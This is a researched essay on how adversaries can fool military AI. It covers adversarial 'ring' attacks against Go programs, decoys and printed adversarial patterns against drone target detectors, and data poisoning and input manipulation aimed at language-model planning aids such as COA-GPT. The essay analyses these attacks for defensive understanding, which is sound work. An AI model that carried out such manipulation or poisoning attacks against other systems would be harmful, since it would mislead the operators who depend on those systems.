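Later work has not settled whether a better design would solve the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. However, they tested against 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and earlier defences could also stop a fixed attack. Meanwhile, finding weaknesses may be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for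 situations in which a program plays badly, without first training an adversary.

Since these tests, KataGo's self-play training has changed, switching to transformer networks in August 2026. According to KataGo's update log, these networks are stronger, but the log includes no results against ring attacks. The vision transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the switch fixed the weakness, but it isn't evidence that the 2026 networks still have it, because they are different networks with different training.

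### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is how often it beats the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is how often it beats its most difficult opponent. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against those who know about rings. If one opponent in a thousand knows, the program wins 98.9% of its games overall. That is too close to 99% for anyone to notice, yet its worst-case win rate is at most 3%.

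A Go program's strength at ordinary play and its resistance to adversaries do not always improve together. As the vision transformer trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary. The program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence became harder to exploit but somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

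A match in July 2026 gives an idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). KataGo could reportedly evaluate 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, apparently through good ordinary play rather than a trap. This was better than many experts had expected, but he told The Korea Times that he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. The best player in the world therefore needed two extra stones for a close match, while Pelrine had given a KataGo program nine and won. The versions and settings differed, but the gap is far too large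 to be explained by skill at Go.

It is not yet known how common such gaps are. *Approximate exploitability* had already reported a trained opponent that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, running at 800 visits per move, but that result also comes from Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that programs trained against a varied population of opponents, such as AlphaStar, which plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, may be more robust. StarCraft II is closer to war than Go is, because both sides move at once and see only part of the map. The KataGo win rates should therefore not be used as an estimate for AlphaStar, let alone for a military decision aid.

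### Does any of this carry over to war?

The adversary had three advantages that an enemy commander would mostly lack. The first is that KataGo did not change while the adversary trained against it. When KataGo's developers later updated it, the original adversary stopped winning, even though the underlying weakness remained. The adversary recovered only because the researchers could download the new versions and train it against them. An officer who has practised a trick against last year's version of an enemy's AI aid is in the same position as the adversary before retraining, and may not know that the aid has been updated.

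An attacker in Go can also play a million games against the program. If the brigade places its reserve once a night, its enemy would need about 2,700 years to observe a million placements. The enemy could train in a simulation instead, but it would need a copy of the brigade's aid, and the simulation would have to be accurate. Go can be simulated exactly because a computer can apply the actual rules of the game. A simulated war contains errors, and a program that trains in it may learn to exploit those errors instead of the opponent's weaknesses.

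Finally, failure had no serious consequences in these games. Winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero is remarkable in Go, since even the best human players almost never beat it, but a commander whose attack has a 6% chance of success will probably lose the force. Pelrine tried one ring attack more than 20 times without great hardship. Preparation can also fail at the first attempt. KataGo answered Shin's opening with an unusual move that he thought was slightly bad, which made his month of preparation useless, but he had two more games in which to recover.

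A headquarters also has a person between the recommendation and the action, whereas KataGo plays its own moves, but this may protect the headquarters less than one would hope. Tseng and colleagues point out that an ordinary amateur could save practically all of KataGo's lost games by taking over at the right moment, but their definition has an all-knowing observer pick that moment. The brigade commander has no such observer, and if her aid fails as KataGo does, it will show near-certainty of success until just before the disaster.

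Go should be an easy place to build a robust program, because it has fixed rules and few legal moves, and the programs are far better than people. Tseng and colleagues argue that if training could not remove one known weakness in Go programs, removing weaknesses will probably be harder in open-ended applications. War certainly gives an attacker more ways to interfere than Go does. Pelrine's wins over other people's programs also show that an attacker doesn't need the enemy's exact system. A force could look for weaknesses in a public model that resembles the enemy's system and teach its officers the ones that a person can exploit.

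I find this persuasive about whether exploitable weaknesses exist, but much less so about whether a commander could use one on the day.

That argument is stronger for the force that owns the aid, which can freeze a version, query it as often as it likes and lose a million simulated battles without casualties. Wang and colleagues found the ring under similar conditions, so their method is better suited to testing one's own system than to defeating someone else's.

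## Deceiving the sensors and the software that labels targets

An enemy who cannot obtain the brigade's decision aid still controls part of its input, because the brigade's sensors observe the enemy's vehicles. The enemy can hide those vehicles, set out decoys, or change how the real vehicles look. What works depends on how the software turns an image into a label.

### From a picture to a label

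A computer stores a video frame as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point. A detector is software that finds objects in the grid and names them. Most detectors use a neural network, which combines the numbers in many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal values until its output is close to the boxes and names people gave. For a new frame, the network produces its own boxes, each with a score for every class of object it was trained to recognise.

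Suppose the brigade's list has three classes, and one box in the northern wood scores 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for building. A common method raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives about 84% for tank, 11% for truck and 4% for building. The map shows a tank with a confidence of 84%. The staff choose a threshold, and the software hides any detection with a confidence below it. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, which are tanks that aren't there, but fewer false negatives, which are tanks that the software misses.

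The 84% only compares the classes on the software's list, so it is not the chance that the object is a tank. The percentages add up to 100 even if the object is something not on the list, such as a haystack. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) investigated how an enemy might hide objects from such software. In one experiment, they filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran the video through three detectors, none of which had a class for Jeeps. Two identified it as a vehicle, but the third often labelled it a building.

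Accuracy figures also depend heavily on the task. On a public set of radar images, networks name the vehicle correctly more than 99% of the time if someone has already cropped each picture around it. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on the same vehicles pasted into wider landscapes, where it had to find them as well as name them. It scored 57 out of 100 on the standard measure for that task. The two scales differ, but a drone searching a wood has to do the second, harder task.

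### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

A person can show a network something unfamiliar without understanding its internal values. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, learned this from a test in its Squad X programme, which was meant to help infantry squads notice people approaching. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

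A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, DARPA's Phil Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, though Root could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Root said that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. The training data covered only a few of the ways a person can look.

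The article appeared in January 2023 and gives no year for the test, so the software is at least about four years old. Scharre told Task & Purpose, which published the article, that the result did not indicate what AI could do even in 2023. Current detectors such as Maven's train on far more varied material than recordings of one squad walking. Training the tested software on a few hours of somersaulting video would presumably have enabled it to detect people somersaulting.

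The test is good evidence that a narrowly trained detector can miss people completely, and that ordinary soldiers who know nothing about software can find this weakness in a day. It is weak evidence of how often a current detector would miss them, because it involved only eight Marines and one system, at least four of the Marines moved in pairs, and the article doesn't report how many the system would have caught walking normally. A sentry would probably have noticed the box, and the Marines had also spent six days in front of the sensor and were not under fire.

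Scharre's more general point has held up better. Training data will always miss some cases, and in war the enemy is looking for them.

### Decoys over Ukraine

A decoy imitates a target familiar to the sensor. Russia launches cheap decoy drones at Ukraine, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, alongside armed Shahed drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both decoys produce a radar echo close to a Shahed's. By July 2026, Russian strikes usually began with many hundreds of armed drones and decoys, sent together to saturate the defences, according to an analysis by the British institute RUSI (summarised in Breaking Defense, 2026).

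According to Aktuálně.cz's *Tady něco nehraje*, a source familiar with the Russian factory told the Associated Press in November 2024 that about half of the drones were decoys. The share has since been somewhat lower. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones, so 40% were decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, put the decoy share for the same month at 38%. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) puts it at 30 to 40% for May 2026.

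A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. Maurin puts a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $2,500 decoy has spent 200 times as much as the attacker. But Ukraine also makes an interceptor drone, the Sting, for about $2,500, which removes the decoy's price advantage. Romanenko (2026) reported in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* that by the end of winter, interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed.

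Ukrainian air defences cannot tell armed drones from decoys, according to Frontliner. If 40% are decoys, the defenders have to shoot down 100 drones to stop 60 armed ones, which raises the cost of stopping each armed drone by two thirds. Decoys use up interceptors even when the defenders know the exact percentage, because any unidentified drone has a 60% chance of carrying a warhead and shooting at it may well be the right decision.

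Recognising a drone's model would help less than it used to. Militarnyi reports that some decoys carry reconnaissance equipment, and in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead (Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*).

Russia's latest gains have come from faster drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine began to intercept a smaller share of all drones. In the last full week of November, jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of the total. Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 77% of them and 91% of the other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The 91% figure includes both ordinary Shaheds and decoys,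 so it doesn't show how many armed drones got through. It also counts downed decoys as stopped, even though Russia built them to draw fire.

None of these figures shows that a decoy has fooled an AI classifier. They measure the load on the whole defence, including radar operators, pilots, gun crews and electronic warfare units. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and later founded a company that develops decoys. One night in January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench near Pokrovsk that Russian troops might already have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person to search the trench. The call had misled people, and the Ukrainians learned from their reaction who held the position. Maurin argues that deception should now also target automated sensing and classification, but presents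 the effect on classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. This admission is easier to believe because a decoy maker has a commercial reason to claim more.

### Patterns designed for the software

An adversarial input can make a network fail on an object that a person would recognise at once. For example, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a program label it a rifle. To design such a pattern, an attacker uses the network's internal values to calculate which changes to the picture would most increase the network's error. An attacker who doesn't have those values must train a substitute network, design the pattern for that, and hope that it also works on the real one.

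Zhang and colleagues measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, which it did correctly 73% of the time, and then attacked it:

| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including internal values | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
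| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew least made the network nearly useless. But these attackers could change every pixel, which nobody can do to an enemy camera's pictures with paint. They also trained their substitute networks on pictures much like the originals, which may have made their lack of knowledge less of a handicap than it would be in war.

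The Jeep experiment tested the attack outdoors. The researchers attached printed patterns to the Jeep and put others on the ground along its route, while the drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detectors. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed versions caused errors at low altitude, such as two boxes around different parts of one Jeep, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At the distances from which armed forces watch, RAND expects that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves.

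Simpler methods can also do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tested software that recognised Mandarin speakers from recordings 82% of the time. A tailored attack reduced this to 70%, whereas ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The tailored attack was harder to detect afterwards, but it failed when the researchers sent the recording by radio. RAND's argument is therefore largely about effort. An enemy who can hide a tank under a net has little reason to spend months designing a pattern that may fail when the camera angle changes.

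The argument has limits, some of which the report acknowledges. It covers only hiding things and leaves decoys for later work. It also leaves out cyberattacks that alter images after the camera records them, although the digital patterns worked almost perfectly. Some later writers accept RAND's doubts about physical attacks and worry about such cyberattacks instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks may fail in the real world, but says cyberattacks on a system's AI are often more practical for anyone who already has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

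An article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes that the US Navy revive the dazzle camouflage of the world wars for use against algorithms. RAND's objection about size applies less to large warships, which are among the few military objects with room for a pattern as big as a football field.

One of RAND's calculations also seems too favourable to the defender. RAND estimates that if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

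Not all drones stay high. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can keep tracking a target by itself on its final approach if it loses contact with its operator, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor*. A printed pattern might mislead such software at close range, but this is conjecture, because RAND's tests used a surveillance drone and the pattern would have only seconds to work.

On the published evidence, a tailored pattern is a poor way to hide a moving tank from a drone far above. The evidence is less settled for ships and for weapons that get close to their targets. RAND's results are also now four years old. DARPA's SABER programme looks for such weaknesses in military AI under more realistic conditions.

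### More sensors

A printed pattern that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar. RAND therefore recommends combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, so that an enemy would have to mislead all of them at once. How much this helps depends on how the software combines them. Suppose three sensors each register a real tank 80% of the time and a decoy 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is general:

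| The map shows a tank if | A real tank appears | A decoy appears |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor registers it | 99% | 94% |
| At least two sensors register it | 90% | 65% |
| All three sensors register it | 51% | 22% |

A majority vote does slightly worse against these decoys than a single sensor would. The strictest rule, which requires every sensor to agree, keeps out most decoys but misses half of the real tanks, and an enemy can then hide a tank by defeating only one sensor. A headquarters that tightens its rule after a week of decoys may therefore make it easier for the enemy to hide real tanks.

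Real sensors also tend to fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car had a camera, radar and a laser rangefinder. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its label for her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The report concludes that something unusual to one sensor may be unusual to the others too, in which case a vote among them fails. It recommends that software track each object over time, whatever its current label.

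That should help against decoys as well. An inflatable tank may look real in any one frame, but over two days it doesn't move, leave tracks or refuel. The enemy can fake some of this activity with extra effort. In the brigade's case, the enemy had sent radio traffic from the wood, and the software treated it as confirmation.

### Retraining on known decoys

Once a defender has examples of a trick, they can retrain the software to handle it. RAND's researchers simulated small radar reflectors on top of vehicles, and their detector's score dropped from 57 to 32. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56. They expect a force could distribute such an update within hours. Noticing the trick could take much longer, because it depends on spot checks and luck.

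Developers can more easily train the software to recognise decoys than to find hidden targets. A decoy appears on the screen, and someone may later film it up close or recover its wreckage, which gives the developers a labelled example. When the software misses a hidden tank, nobody knows there is an error to learn from. Maurin likewise expects a new false signature to work best the first time it is used, before the other side has confirmed examples to train on.

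The deceiver can change its methods too. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia modifying its attack drones in response to Ukrainian defences on a timescale of weeks. Retraining against known deceptions may not stop new ones. Training the Go programs easily stopped each known ring attack, but a slightly different ring then worked. Retraining also cannot recover a difference the sensor never recorded. If a Gerbera and a Shahed give almost the same radar echo, training on more radar examples will not help the software tell them apart, so the defender needs a camera or a microphone.

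Some defences weaken the software they protect. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare networks, each trained on a different third of the data, in case an enemy stole the one in use. Under attack, these networks were right only 10 to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for one trained on all the data. Scrambling each image's pixels before the network processed them made attacks much less effective, but reduced the network's accuracy by 20%.

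### Deceiving the enemy into showing itself

Stephan Pikner, writing in the US Army's journal Military Review (2021), assumes that the enemy will have many sensors and good software to combine their data. Pikner argues that by 2035 it will be almost impossible to hide a whole formation from all of these sensors, so the Army should present more apparent targets than the enemy can deal with. Pikner calls this the "fog of war machines", a phrase borrowed from RAND's *Military Deception* (2019).

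The aim of creating a phantom brigade is to find the enemy's best weapons, which are normally well hidden. An enemy whose software proposes the phantom as a target will want a closer look, and may switch on radars or bring missile launchers out of cover to strike it. American forces would be waiting to attack the radars and launchers. The phantom would have to imitate every sign of a real unit, including radio traffic, soldiers' social media posts and contracts with local suppliers.

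Pikner wants to begin in peacetime, when potential enemies are collecting the data they will train their software on. The Army would record how its own units appear to every kind of sensor and try to influence what others learn from watching them, which amounts to a slow form of data poisoning. It would also save some of its ways of hiding for a real war, because an enemy that saw them in every exercise would learn to look for other signs. Holding methods back conflicts with the usual military advice to train as you fight, and units would go to war with methods they had rarely used.

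Maurin's fake radio call worked on the same principle, but it drew out two soldiers instead of a missile launcher. The Russians at Pokrovsk had sent them to check a suspicious report. At the scale Pikner has in mind, the idea is still a forecast, and it depends on the enemy exposing something valuable in response. An enemy with plenty of cheap drones could send one to check a phantom brigade and keep its launchers under cover.

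## Misleading the stage that recommends a course of action

A planning aid can give bad advice even when every label on its map is right. Suppose the enemy puts real tanks in the northern wood, where the drone will film them. The software labels them correctly and the aid recommends moving the reserve north, but the enemy's main attack crosses in the south. To arrange this, the enemy needs some idea of how the aid turns a map into a plan.

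### From a mission to a set of plans

Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, built COA-GPT, an experimental planning aid, on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. That model is now several generations old, but their 2024 paper, *COA-GPT*, includes the instructions they gave it, so an outsider can follow each step.

The instructions tell the model that it is assisting a commander and give it a few lines of doctrine, which name the standard offensive and defensive tasks and six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack. The staff then supply the mission in plain language, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type, side and position. One version also takes a map image.

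The model returns one or more plans within seconds. Each has a name, a summary of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets or to engage a particular enemy unit. COA-GPT does not rank its plans. The commander picks one, asks for changes in plain English and approves the result. The program simulates the battle and reports a score and the losses only after this approval.

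Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost or driven back over a bridge. Without any human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert who controlled the units throughout the battle. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods, possibly because it gave each unit a single order at the start and never changed it.

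The enemy in this test was very easy to plan against. The game's built-in program moved most of its units to fixed positions at three crossings, where they fired at whatever came into range, and one aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The list gave the true position of every enemy unit. The result therefore shows that a language model can write a workable plan from complete and correct data, but it does not show how the model would perform against deception. Goecks and Waytowich list an enemy with its own intentions as future work.

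### What an opponent could forecast

Much of the information such an aid uses is public. The US Army publishes its planning manuals, both sides have maps of the river, and an enemy can often guess an objective because only a few places are worth taking.

An opponent could enter all this, with guesses for the rest, into the same model or a similar one. Any paying customer could use GPT-4 Turbo. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) describe a Chinese task-planning system built around DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download. In *你的專屬 AI 參謀* ("Your Own AI Staff Officer"), 謝 builds a Taiwanese wargaming aid on an open model that runs offline, partly because questions sent to an online service could leak military plans. An officer who asks a public model what the enemy will do runs the same risk, since the questions may reveal which attack the officer is considering.

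A copy of the brigade's decision aid is less useful to an attacker who has to guess the aid's inputs. Suppose the copy makes the same recommendation as the aid 90% of the time when given the same inputs. The recommendation depends on whether the northern bridge can carry a tank, and the attacker guesses this correctly 60% of the time. If a wrong guess reverses the copy's advice, its forecast is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of cases. In the reserve game, attacking in the South was worthwhile only if the attacker was more than 60% sure that the reserve was in the North. If both recommendations were equally likely beforehand, the copy's forecast would not justify the attack. Reading the engineers' report on the bridge would help the attacker more than improving the copy.

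### What an opponent could distort

Each entry in COA-GPT's list of units has an identification number, type, side and position. It has no field for how certain this information is or when a sensor last saw the unit, so a decoy mislabelled as a tank looks as certain as a real one.

The list also cannot show which areas nobody has searched. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance of tanks in the southern wood, and a drone would notice them 80% of the time. If the drone searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If the enemy jams the drone and it never searches, the chance should stay at 50%. The list shows no tanks in the wood in either case, so jamming the drone may help the enemy as much as a search that finds nothing.

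Whether a false pattern works depends more on the design of the aid. An enemy might move bridging equipment up before each of several small raids, so that the aid learns to treat the equipment as a warning, and then attack without it. This could work against an aid that learns from past events. It would not work against COA-GPT, which starts afresh with each mission, unless the staff included the earlier raids in the mission description.

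Poisoned sources are potentially worse, because one false entry can affect many plans. If someone alters a table of bridge capacities, every plan that uses the table will contain the error, even if the aid's reasoning is sound. The planning tools in the US Air Force's trials relied heavily on such tables.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force compares planning aids with people in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first, in 2025, the colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error", Breaking Defense reported. The second, that August, required plans to strike a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in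 "roughly eight seconds". The tools worked about 400 times faster than staff, but some of their plans were wrong.

In the third trial, in September 2025, tools from six companies and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. Some problems were routine for the Air Force, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were less familiar, such as investigating a strange radio signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard. The team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up.

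Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had one hour and used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of this, but the best tools retained all of it.

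The company whose tool scored 97% had also done a lot of preparation by hand, putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance for the software. Breaking Defense gives no scores for the other five tools, so the published figures compare the best tool with people in general. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps the Air Force counts towards an executable plan.

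Breaking Defense mentions no enemy who could react to the plans. Evaluators graded the plans, not their results, so the 97% is the share that a force could sensibly carry out, not the share that would have beaten an opponent. Sending the brigade's reserve north is a viable and tactically valid plan even if the attack comes in the south. Perfect recall also has a drawback if an enemy has tampered with the documents. The best tools would use a false figure for a missile's accuracy in every plan, whereas a tired officer might forget it or doubt it from experience.

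### A digital chief of staff in China

A research team at China's National University of Defence Technology tested its aid in a simulated beach landing. Bo Huang led the team's paper, which the journal *Command Control and Simulation* published on 12 March 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The team has already built the aid into a command platform that can support battalions.

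The Chinese aid works more like a chief of staff than the rival to human commanders that headlines described. Its language model sorts incoming battlefield reports, mainly to identify what the commander still needs to find out. During the landing, it flagged that nobody had located the enemy's reserves and recommended sending reconnaissance units, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The aid should therefore be harder to mislead by withholding data than COA-GPT, whose unit list cannot represent such a gap.

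The researchers compared the aid with five military experts who had served for 12 years on average and had studied amphibious warfare. Digi24 reports that the aid helped the command team act 43% faster. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber writes that it shortened the decision cycle by 43%, which is a larger gain, because acting 43% faster reduces the time by only 30%. In its headline, Digi24 also credits the aid with 90% precision in assault tests. The figure of over 90% describes how accurately the aid recalled important information while jamming disrupted communications, not the share of decisions that were right.

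Five experts in one type of operation are a small sample. Neither CW Pakistan nor DonanımHaber reports who played the defender, or whether the aid made the landing more likely to succeed. News reports on such research also need some caution, because Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the South China Morning Post misreported an earlier paper from the same journal. The new aid is easy to confuse with a "virtual commander" at China's National Defence University, which had full command in computer wargames but was confined to a laboratory, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*.

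The researchers acknowledge a cold-start problem, in which the aid has no reference point for its advice if a commander is new or has no recorded decisions. An opponent might therefore expect the aid to be least useful just after a change of command. A long record could also be a weakness, because an enemy who has studied a commander's past choices may be able to predict advice that follows them. This is an inference from the design, and the reports describe no attempt to exploit it. DonanımHaber reports that the team trained the aid for coastal operations and has not fully tested it in cities or mountains.

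### Scope, data and the people using the aid

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the limits of military decision aids under scope, data and human-machine interaction. These limits help explain why an aid that does well in a trial may do badly in war.

Scope covers whether the aid suits the question. One risk is unfamiliar input, which the Chinese aid might receive in mountains. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from those about people. Distance, speed and the state of the road determine whether the reserve can drive to the northern bridge by noon, but whether the enemy will attack there depends on someone who may be trying to distort the forecast. CSET regards some of that uncertainty as irreducible, yet a language model may state both answers with the same assurance. Similarly, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), published in the Chinese military's newspaper,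 PLA Daily, argues that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

Data about war is scarce because there are few wars. What a headquarters collects also depends on where its sensors are and what the enemy lets them detect. In DASH, both sides worked from documents the organisers had prepared, and one company had time to clean them. A brigade under attack receives late and contradictory reports, and nobody may have time to put them in order. The 97% may therefore fall even if the enemy does not try to interfere.

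The third group concerns the people using the aid. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. This gives an enemy an advantage that fooling an image classifier does not. If the brigade's aid recommends moving the reserve north, it can add a fluent explanation that cites eight tanks and matching radio traffic. The explanation makes these look like independent reasons, even though the enemy supplied both.

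### How steady a language model's advice is

An enemy can plan around an aid more easily if the aid gives the same advice each time, and can manipulate it more easily if one false report reliably changes that advice. Wargames with language models could measure both tendencies, but many of them measure something else.

In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) compared a model with people in a simulated crisis set in 2026. An American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces block the ships that try to help it. Two versions of a senior White House committee managed the crisis at the same time, one made up of people and the other run with a version of GPT-4 that had no special training. This kind of comparison can show how a model's choices differ from those of officials. Testers have to run the same crisis many times to measure the model's consistency, then change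 one report and repeat the runs to measure how easily the model can be manipulated.

Testers need enough runs to distinguish the effect of a deception from chance. Suppose an aid recommends North in 60 of 100 runs, and in 80 of 100 after someone inserts a false report of bridging equipment. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. With only ten runs of each, the same rates would give six and eight, a difference that could easily be luck.

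Goecks and Waytowich provide some evidence that advice varies. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so they attribute the spread in COA-GPT's scores to differences among the plans it generated for the same mission. But they generated only five plans for each version of the tool and simulated each plan ten times. Five plans are too few to estimate reliably how often another would resemble them. An opponent who consulted a copy of such a tool only once might get a plan that the copy in actual use never recommends, so the opponent should ask many times and count how often each plan appears.

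Manipulation may not require false reports, since Foster's experiments suggest that the order of true reports can matter. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may be more consistent, but to find out, a force would have to test the model its enemy uses with inputs like the enemy's.

### Steering the enemy's interpretation

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argue that armies can no longer hide and should instead influence how the enemy interprets what it sees. They want planners to deceive both enemy commanders and the AI that informs them.

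Askew and Salinas draw their evidence from history. At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army, including a weak centre. They attacked it, as he wanted, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used real and fictitious units, radio traffic and double agents to strengthen a German belief that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders then held reserves there for a landing that never came. Askew and Salinas conclude that adversaries trust intelligence that fits what they already expect.

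Both cases show people deceiving people, and Askew and Salinas report no test on an AI system. The principle that reinforcing an expectation is easier than reversing it could still apply to AI, because it does not depend entirely on human psychology. Suppose an aid that weighs evidence perfectly puts the chance of a northern attack at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A report that is twice as likely before a northern attack as before a southern one raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. Evidence four times as likely before a southern attack as before a northern one would only bring the odds to even, so an enemy would need still stronger evidence to make the aid expect a southern attack.

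A deceiver must know the aid's starting estimate, though. The Allies knew which landing site the Germans considered more likely, but the starting estimate of enemy software is much harder to discover. A language model also may not weigh evidence in this way, as Foster's results suggest.

Hannibal's method has an advantage against an aid that compares several sensors, because what the sensors detect is real. More observation would have confirmed that his centre was weak, and real tanks in the northern wood will pass any check for decoys. The drawback is that the deception ties up real forces. The tanks in the wood are unavailable for the attack in the south, and Hannibal's centre had to fight the Romans.

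Askew and Salinas also suggest breaking the enemy's trust in its AI by overloading it with false signals, giving it unfamiliar data or attacking its sensors. This works against their main proposal, because steering the brigade's aid towards the northern bridge succeeds only if the commander follows its advice, and after a week of false alarms she may ignore it. A force could still use both methods at different times or against different headquarters, but planners have to decide whether they want the enemy commander to trust the aid during the operation.

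### Data Deserts and Inverse Logic

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia, a middle power, cannot match China or the United States in AI and should instead learn to undermine other countries' AI. It proposes two stopgaps, meant to be cheap and immediately available, while Australia builds a fuller counter-AI capability.

A Data Desert is an area in which the enemy's AI receives little usable information, because the defender jams sensors, sends false signals and keeps its own units silent. In peacetime, the government would apply the same idea by reducing its online presence and removing doctrine from public sources. The author expects this to leave the enemy's AI blind.

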